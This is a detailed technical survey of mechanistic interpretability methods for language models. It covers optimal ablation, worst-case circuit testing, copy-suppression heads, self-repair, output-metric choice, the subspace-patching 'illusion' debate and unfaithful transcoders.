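The athlete example shows that a replacement can do two kinds of damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call them deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information that causes errors in later components. Suppose a model uses one component to tell two equally common inputs apart and always assigns 100% to the answer it gives. If the component's information disappeared, the model should assign 50% to each answer, for a KL divergence of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the model assigns 100%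 to the wrong answer, and the KL divergence is infinite. Only the first figure reflects how much the component's information mattered.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average, over prompts x, of KL(M(x), M(x with the component set to a))

Here M(x) is the full model's output. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Zeros and means are constants, and activations from randomly chosen prompts are a random mixture of constants. The expected damage from a mixture is an average of the damage from each constant in it, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the least harmful one. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, so they only approximate the best constant.

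Across all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component caused 11% as much damage on the indirect-object task as replacing its activations with zeros, 33% as much as using means and 18% as much as using activations from a random prompt. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than these replacements do, so the extra damage they cause must come from spoofing. Spoofing therefore accounts for most of the damage measured by the older methods, at least for these components.

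When Li and Janson searched for circuits in the same model, limited to 1,000 of about 32,500 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 32% lower than the best under ablation with matched corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit also scored closer to the best available under optimal ablation than under the other methods. Searches under optimal ablation found circuits of the same size with only 29% less error, whereas searches under the other methods found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error. Li and Janson argue that a thorough manual study probably found the important components, so a measure is more believable if the circuit from that study scores as nearly optimal. This is reasonable but partly circular, because the score is supposed to help test whether that circuit is reliable.

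The method also helped locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Li and Janson hid the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and measured how much of the lost probability each group of attention layers restored. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6% at the last token, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored an average of 1.7%. When they used random noise instead, as earlier researchers had, the peak was 20.2% and the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 was 7.0%. The important layers therefore stood out more clearly with the optimal constant.

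A drawback of optimal ablation is that it fits the constants to minimise the error, and so optimises the faithfulness score itself. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants might activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, but think this unlikely because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Their argument is less reassuring for GPT-2 small, which has backup name movers that take over when the main name movers are ablated.

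The experimenter still has to choose how to fit the constants. Li and Janson fitted separate constants for different token positions in their tests of single components but one constant for all positions in their circuits. Unlike a single constant, separate constants can preserve the position information that X-Proportion's disputed connection carries. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues fit the constant to minimise the loss on the task's text, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the model's own predictions. A constant that corrected some of the model's mistakes would do well by the MIB standard and badly by Li and Janson's.

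### Searching for the worst prompts

An average score reveals little about the prompts on which a circuit fails, however well the replacement activations are chosen. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for those prompts directly. They tested the indirect-object circuit, the circuit for documenting Python functions and a third that completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, ablated everything outside the circuit for all one million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. They also ran a milder version in which the two prompts in each pair differed only in the crucial details, as in the original studies.

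| Circuit | Pairs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The maximum divergence of 8.83 for matched indirect-object prompts lies 15 standard deviations above the mean. If the model is almost certain of a name, a divergence that large means the circuit gives the name a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The later-year circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs in the harsher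 test, its top prediction matched the model's.

One objection to the harsher test is that it measures spoofing, because the corrupted prompt can mention a different place and object, and the ablation then inserts false information about those as well. This probably explains much of the ninefold difference between the two means for the indirect-object circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the design by arguing that Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them should be harmless. The design is a fair test of whether the circuit is self-sufficient, but the matched results are better evidence against the circuit because they show severe failures without the extra interference.

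Failures that follow a pattern can point to missing components. Six of the ten worst pairs in the harsher indirect-object test involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. For the first six, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they have not identified any such parts.

Any sample may miss the worst case, but it can be used to bound how common bad cases are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be at or above the true 99th percentile with at least 95% probability. Their million pairs are not independent because they reuse the same prompts. Counting them cautiously as 1,000 samples gives about 93% confidence in the same bound, which does not limit how bad the remaining 1% of cases can be.

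Formal verification can check every case within a stated range. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied it to small image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using software that proves properties of neural networks. They required a circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the model's for every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. Across four sets of images, 38–58% of circuits found with zero ablation met this requirement, as did 33–63% of those found with mean ablation. When the researchers built the requirement into the search, every circuit met it, with little change in size. This search took about 90 minutes per circuit on one of the sets, while the ordinary methods took a fraction of a second. Current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

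## An attention head that pushed against the right answer

One of the two negative heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). Replacing its output with an activation from a corrupted prompt raises the logit difference, so the head looks harmful by that score. This is puzzling because training adjusts every part of a model to improve its predictions.

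McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained the head in *Copy Suppression* by studying it on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They found that it mostly does one job, which improves the model's predictions on average but is unhelpful when the answer is a name that has already appeared.

### Copy suppression in three steps

Suppose the prompt is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head's part in the prediction goes as follows:

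1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that is already in the prompt, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

Copying is often a good guess, since a word that has already appeared in a text is more likely than usual to appear again. But it is sometimes wrong, and the head counteracts it by lowering the logit of the repeated word. If "love" started with a logit of 6 and "war" with 5, and these were the only candidates, "war" would have a probability of 27%. Taking 2 off the logit of "love" raises that to 73%. The web text contains many similar cases. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the earlier layers predict another "Adobe", and suppressing it helps the correct word, "passwords".

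On the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so the head suppresses "Mary" as it would "love", except that the copied word is now correct. The same mechanism explains why some heads suppress the right continuation of a repeated sequence of random tokens, as earlier researchers had found. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several families of models on both tasks, and among heads that suppressed the right answer on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Someone who studied only one of the tasks could easily have mistaken this general mechanism for a specialised one.

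McDougall and colleagues first checked the three steps on real text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and 80% of the sample fitted all three. They then tested nearly the whole vocabulary by examining the head's weights, without running any text. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten that the head suppressed most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "that". For 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of the token made the head attend to it more than to any other.

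These percentages describe simplified inputs that represent one token at a time. In real text, the word the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. The explanation of the head's attention was less accurate. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the real representation of the most important earlier words with the simplified one, the head's attention to them, which had averaged only 0.21, typically fell by 0.09.

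### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To find out how much of the head's effect these steps explain, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else that the head does. For each earlier token in the prompt, the head adds a vector to the residual stream. They applied two filters to these vectors:

- **Output filter:** from each vector, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.
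- **Attention filter:** keep only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the preceding layers predict most strongly, and replace the others with averages.

In the example, the first filter would remove any effect that attending to "love" has on unrelated words. The second would remove what the head copies from "fair" or "in", because the model doesn't expect either word next.

They compared the filtered head with complete removal of its direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on loss. Let D be the average KL divergence between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions after an intervention. Then:

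effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head mean-ablated)

If removing the whole head gave a divergence of 0.10 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.02, copy suppression would explain 80% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9%. It was 81.1% with only the output filter and 95.2% with only the attention filter. Copy suppression explained the most, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases that removing the head changed most.

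This test is demanding in one respect, because it removes most of a single component's output instead of treating the component as a unit. It also covers general text, whereas Wang and colleagues' 87% applies to sentences from 15 templates. But the 76.9% should be compared with other heads' scores, not with zero. McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of filtering to other heads in the last three layers, and for many of them it preserved over half of the effect, although none scored as high as head 10.7. Some of the score therefore reflects how much of the effect the filters preserve for heads in general.

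The attention filter is also lenient, since it selects which tokens may contribute but leaves the head's attention to them unchanged. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This preserved only 25% of the effect, even without filtering the output. Allowing for related words and fitting two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%.

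Changing the score matters as much as changing the filter. McDougall and colleagues repeated the main test with loss instead of KL divergence. Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's average effect on loss, but only 45% when they ignored the sign of each change before averaging. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so many errors cancel in the first calculation. The 45% figure is therefore a better measure of whether the explanation predicts what the head does in individual cases.

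The 23.1% that remains unexplained need not be a separate function. Some of it is probably copy suppression that the filters fail to recognise. After attending to "prisons", for example, the head may suppress "prison" most, and the output filter discards this effect. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed, and in 90% of those the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word. Another part involves the head's attention, which depends partly on a signal separate from the prediction of the token itself. They could not say what this signal represents. They also concluded from the stricter attention test that the head has other important functions. But the test's 57 worst failures suggest otherwise, because in 39 of them the head attended most to a capitalised word, which looks like a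 name that the test failed to recognise as copied. The explanation also doesn't specify how strongly the head will suppress a word in a given context.

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in models with up to about 6 billion parameters. Such heads were weaker in two larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The heads of these two models did not divide into ones that helped and ones that hurt on the indirect-object task, so the larger models seem to solve it differently.

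### How much of an ablation the model undoes

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues found when they ablated the three name movers. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from prompts about three unrelated people. Head 10.7 then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".

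They measured each later component's share of the repair as:

share = (its contribution after ablation − its contribution before) / (sum of these changes over all later components)

If a head contributed −2 to the logit difference before the ablation and −1 after it, it has repaired 1 unit of damage, even though it still favours the wrong name. By this measure, head 10.7 and the other negative head accounted for 39% of the repair. Backup heads, which supplied much of the rest, respond in the opposite way. The name movers' output normally reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary", and removing that output increases it.

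*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both responses in Pythia-410M, an open model of about 400 million parameters. As the experimenters successively removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, copy suppression fell towards zero and backup heads contributed more. When they cut only the direct connections from those ten heads to later heads, suppression still weakened, but the backups hardly responded. The backups must therefore depend on a less direct route.

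Self-repair also occurs when models recall facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, Google DeepMind researchers ablated each attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the ablation should have removed, partly because attention layers contributed more and partly because MLP layers suppressed the top answer less. The model had been trained without dropout, which rules out Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout is necessary for backups.

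Rushing and Nanda measured repair for individual heads on a million tokens of general text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token when nothing else changes. Suppose this is 0.5. Without any response from the rest of the model, ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3:

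self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

A researcher who ablated this head and looked only at the output would estimate its contribution at 0.2, less than half of what it supplies. The underestimate is larger when several components are interchangeable. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations combined.

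Repair varies so much between prompts that no fixed correction would make these estimates accurate. Rushing and Nanda found that the repair was sometimes larger than the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They consider the problem manageable when the aim is only to separate important components from unimportant ones, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually stand out even after partial repair. Components near the threshold could still be misclassified.

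Part of the repair involves no other component. Before a model converts its final vector into logits, LayerNorm divides the vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector usually makes the vector smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and amplifies what remains. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit gains about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. The effect seems to matter less for dedicated backup heads, since the known ones kept about 80% of their response when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

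The amplification also depends on how the experimenter removes the head. Rushing and Nanda examined one late head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation shrank the divisor on all of these tokens, while replacing the head's output with activations from other text shrank it on 91%. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

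It is unclear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers receive a partial answer and correct its remaining errors. A later head would then do a job only if an earlier one had left it undone. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, and begin to do so on this task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, heads that perform basic steps early in a computation, such as previous-token and induction heads, don't seem to have replacements, which counts against this explanation.

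Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. They tested four newer models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the effect on the answer. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal from those neurons, and 52 of the 68 worked against it. They selected units associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of these models. Still, copy suppression is a clear example of what they describe, because head 10.7 opposes the name movers before anyone ablates them.

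### What different output scores detect

Head 10.7 looks harmful when the score is logit difference on one task and mildly useful when it is loss on general text. The choice of output score can therefore change whether a component appears harmful or useful. In a made-up case, the only possible next tokens are "Mary", "John" and "them", with logits of 5, 2 and 3. An ablation lowers the logits of both names by 4, to 1 and −2, and leaves "them" at 3.

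| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | 3 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.17 | −2.13 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 84% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 1.51 |
| Loss, if the text continues with "Mary" | 0.17 | 2.13 |

The model now answers "them", and every score except logit difference reflects the change. Whether this counts against logit difference depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The ablation removed the model's tendency to answer with a name, but not its preference for the right name over the wrong one.

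Zhang and Nanda (2023) treat this insensitivity as an advantage in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head helps produce a sensible sentence, but it doesn't help choose between Mary and John, so it doesn't belong in a circuit for that choice. Using logit difference as the metric excludes the head, whereas using the probability of "Mary" would include it.

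They also compared the scores on real heads. They used a corrupted prompt in which Mary, not John, gives the drink, so that "John" becomes the right answer, and restored each head's activation from the clean prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Probability detected only head 10.7.

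The probability score missed head 11.10 because the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts. No head could lower that by more than 0.03, and detection required a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer started at 0.0005, and the score detected neither negative head. Logit difference still detected both, because a logit has no lower limit.

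The score can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and compared the effects at the subject's last token and its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The same interventions therefore give much stronger support to an earlier theory, that models look up facts at the subject's last token, when they are scored by probability.

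Even so, a better score can't make up for unsuitable prompts. Using logit difference with the prompts that swapped the giver, Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every combination of methods.

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference because it is roughly linear in what components add to the residual stream, whereas a component's effect on probability depends on the starting point. In the example with "love" and "war", a change of 2 raised the probability of "war" from 27% to 73%. If "war" had started 4 ahead, the same change would have raised it from 98.2% to 99.8%. Log probability has a similar problem near certainty, where it can hardly rise. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when the top answer does. If five components each contribute a fifth of what the model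 needs to get an answer right, accuracy may not change until the experimenter restores the last one, which then appears responsible for the whole effect.

The linearity describes what happens to a component's output once that output is in the stream, but it doesn't account for later components that respond to the output. One such component is head 10.7, whose own output depends on how strongly the name movers predict "Mary".

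Logit difference can also produce false positives, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The score rises if the right answer becomes more likely or if the wrong one becomes less likely. In a corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, where "Mary" has a logit of 2 and "John" has 5. A patch disrupts the model so badly that both fall to 1. The logit difference is now 0, which is halfway back to the clean value:

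(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 50%

The logit for "Mary" fell, so the patch has restored nothing about Mary. Looking at the two logits separately would expose the mistake, and so would the log probability of "Mary" if probability had shifted from it to other tokens.

If researchers use KL divergence to compare the model's whole output with that of the clean run, they don't have to choose a wrong answer, and they don't give false credit for damage. But KL divergence is insensitive to changes in the probability of unlikely tokens. If the intact model gives the word that comes next a probability of 0.2%, and an ablation halves it to 0.1%, the loss on that word rises by 0.69. The KL divergence can be as low as 0.0004, because the rest of the distribution has barely changed. McDougall and colleagues think such cases are part of the reason their explanation did worse on loss.

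Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several scores, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most if they disagree. This is good advice for a task with two competing answers, but it would not have helped McDougall and colleagues with most of their data, because ordinary text supplies a correct next word but no particular wrong word whose logit could be subtracted.

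## Patches and substitute parts that reach the right output by another route

A researcher can choose a suitable output score, see exactly the change an explanation predicts, and still be wrong about what caused it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch part of an activation instead of the whole. Transcoders, which are more readable substitutes for a model's layers, have a similar problem, because they can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the same way.

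### Patching a single direction

Whole components often do several jobs at once, so researchers also look for smaller units. Many think that a model stores a piece of information, such as which of two names came first, as a direction in an activation. A direction is a fixed combination of the activation's numbers, and the projection onto it measures how much of that combination the activation contains. Patching a direction v, which has length 1, changes only this projection:

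patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

Here a is the activation on the prompt under study, a′ is the activation on the other prompt, and v·a is the projection of a onto v.

Such a patch can change the output as intended only if the two prompts differ along v and changes along v can affect the output. A direction that the model uses has both properties. But a direction can also have both because it is the sum of two unrelated parts, one with each property. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that passes a number x through three neurons and outputs x again.

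| Neuron | Value | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | Disconnected: varies with the input but cannot affect the output |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Dormant: could affect the output but never varies |
| 3 | x | 1 | Carries the input to the output |

When x is 1, the neurons hold (1, 0, 1), and when x is 5, they hold (5, 0, 5). Patching neuron 3 from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone changes nothing. But suppose the experimenter patches the direction halfway between those two, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

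1. The projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
2. Adding 4/√2 times v raises neurons 1 and 2 by 2 each, giving (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the patch had replaced x, yet neuron 3 still holds the old value. The patch used the difference in neuron 1 to push neuron 2 to a value it never has in an ordinary run. Copying neurons 1 and 2 in full would have set them to 5 and 0 and left the output at 1. Patching one direction within a group of neurons can therefore change the output even when patching the whole group does not.

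### An MLP layer that seemed to carry the names' positions

MLP layers in real models leave a lot of room for this. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed into a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in which the neurons can vary have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues studied MLP layer 8 (counted from zero), which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The S-inhibition heads mainly signal to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP layer.

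To look for the position signal, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the output as intended. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". If the patch transfers the position signal, the model should switch to the repeated name. They measured this with the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

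FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.75, the FLDD is 50%. An FLDD above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name. They also reported interchange accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the model's top prediction is the repeated name.

They then split each direction into a disconnected part and a connected part and patched each part separately. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later in the model, so for directions there, they counted as disconnected the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend.

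| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

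The direction in the MLP layer behaves like the one in the toy network. Patching along it removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. The direction in the residual stream, however, keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. The S-inhibition heads are also the only components whose contribution to that direction depends on the order of the names, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

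Overfitting doesn't explain the result in the MLP layer, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. The restriction to one direction doesn't explain it either. When Makelov and colleagues searched for 100 directions at once, they reached an FLDD of 62%, which fell to 17% when they patched the connected and disconnected parts as separate directions.

Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in a copy of the layer with random weights, adding the change caused by each patch to the real layer's output, and found a direction with an even larger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend mainly on where the layer is. The position signal passes through the residual stream at that point, so some combination of neurons will vary with it, and another combination can write to the direction that the name movers use. The researchers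 therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

The same pattern appeared for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in a test on 40 pairs of facts. For example, patching one direction in an MLP layer might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such patches often worked, but patching the whole layer or only the connected part of the direction did not.

This may explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to the weights of one MLP layer. ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits by changing a single direction, and in layers 20 to 35 the approximation and the edits had very similar effects. The approximation depended almost entirely on the disconnected part. Without that part, the rewrite score, which is 1 when the model is certain of the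 new answer, was always below 0.001. A successful edit therefore doesn't necessarily show that the layer stored the original fact.

### The dispute over calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometric analysis but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They argue that even a direction the model uses can have a disconnected part, because activations vary in many ways that don't affect the next step of the computation.

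Their example is neuron 3 in the toy network, which undoubtedly carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching this part from x = 5 into x = 1 produces only 20% of the intended change, raising the output to 1.8. The genuine direction therefore looks illusory by this test too.

However, the 20% figure depends on the length of the connected part, which is about 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the connected part to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it, but they wrongly expect this to increase the loss. The test still doesn't work after rescaling, because the illusory direction also passes. A network with one output has only one connected direction, so every direction's connected part lies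 along it. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works in an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also count an interchange accuracy of about 4% as finding nothing. When they repeated the experiment, they got 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They add that FLDD can be large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the FLDD is about 50%. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but in the original experiment the model's average logit difference was about 3.3, so a decrease of 46.7% was a substantial change of roughly 1.5.

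But interchange accuracy, like other accuracy scores, can miss components that share a job. In Wu and colleagues' results, every head in layer 8 scored 0% by itself, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. A score near zero therefore does not show that a head is unimportant.

The reply's objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the search could succeed without finding anything that applies to other facts. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined as a co-author for the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

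The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a model an explanation should refer to. In the toy network, the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 contributes x to the output, and the direction at right angles to it, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), contributes −x. Neuron 3 contributes another x. One can therefore describe the network as computing x − x + x, and the patch as changing one of two real contributions that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a fact about the network that a good method should reveal.

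Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is possible, and that nobody has a definition of the true explanation that would settle the matter. But they doubt that real models contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also prefer to treat attention heads and MLP layers as the natural units, because the two have different functions. The experiment with random weights is the best evidence for their caution, because it shows that finding the direction reveals little about what the MLP layer has learned, whatever researchers call that direction.

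### What an intervention can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions from interventions than the evidence allows. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
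- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** On a particular prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse?

An intervention supports a claim about the average effect of a particular change on the tested prompts. It does not show that the changed activations are the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Joshi and colleagues make the same point about circuits. If ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that shows the effect of the ablation, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

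By this standard, the FLDD of 46.7% is good evidence that the patch changes the output, but it doesn't favour either side's account of why. The limit seems too strict if it rules out all claims about individual prompts, because a researcher can run a language model twice on the same prompt, with and without an edit, and observe the difference directly. It is harder to interpret the edit, for example to tell whether it changed the model's information about the order of the names or only imitated the result. Several interventions together can narrow this down. Makelov and colleagues based their suspicion on a comparison of patches to the direction, its two parts and the whole layer, and no single one of those patches would have justified it.

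### Transcoders and the absolute-value example

A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer, and researchers train it to produce the same output. It has many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the input, becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold, and adds its own fixed vector to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises two quantities at once:

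training objective = reconstruction error + sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the layer's. The sparsity penalty rises with the number and strength of active features, so training favours transcoders that use few of them, which makes their computation easier to interpret.

A transcoder with low reconstruction error closely matches the output of the layer it replaces on the data, but it may compute that output differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms return the same list. The problem is less serious for a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a single activation down into features, because it isn't meant to describe a computation. Replacing one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder can depart from the model, since its output has to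 match at every layer. But the computation within a layer can still differ, and may then give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrates this with a layer that takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so two neurons for each number are enough:

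|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the two expected features for each position almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature for p as a whole:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

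Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the three numbers sum to 3, so the feature activates at 1 and outputs exactly p. On an input with only one non-zero number, the sum is at most 1, so the feature stays inactive. The ordinary features for the first three positions have changed to stop responding to p. The transcoder can now handle p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But the original layer treats the three numbers separately and has no special mechanism for p.

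Memorisation requires both repetition and pressure towards sparsity. When Olah varied the two, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. A transcoder feature that memorises p would be faithful if the layer itself had memorised p, as real models probably do with some of their data. Reconstruction error cannot show whether the layer did, because the transcoder gives the right output for p either way.

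A small change to the input can distinguish them. If the first number in p falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). The sum is now 2.9, so the special feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), which is wrong in two places. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, captures this difference. For the first three positions at p, with one row per output, the two Jacobians are:

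| | Original layer | Special feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

To fix this, Olah adds the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training objective. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the whole Jacobian would take too much computation in a large model, so the method compares how the two outputs respond to changes in random directions, which gives the same answer on average. This removed the special feature, but the ordinary features for those three positions remained slightly distorted.

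Olah acknowledges weaknesses in the remedy. A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would affect the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so a real layer's Jacobian probably includes side effects of neurons shared between features, which a readable substitute should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and the note tests the remedy only on this toy problem.

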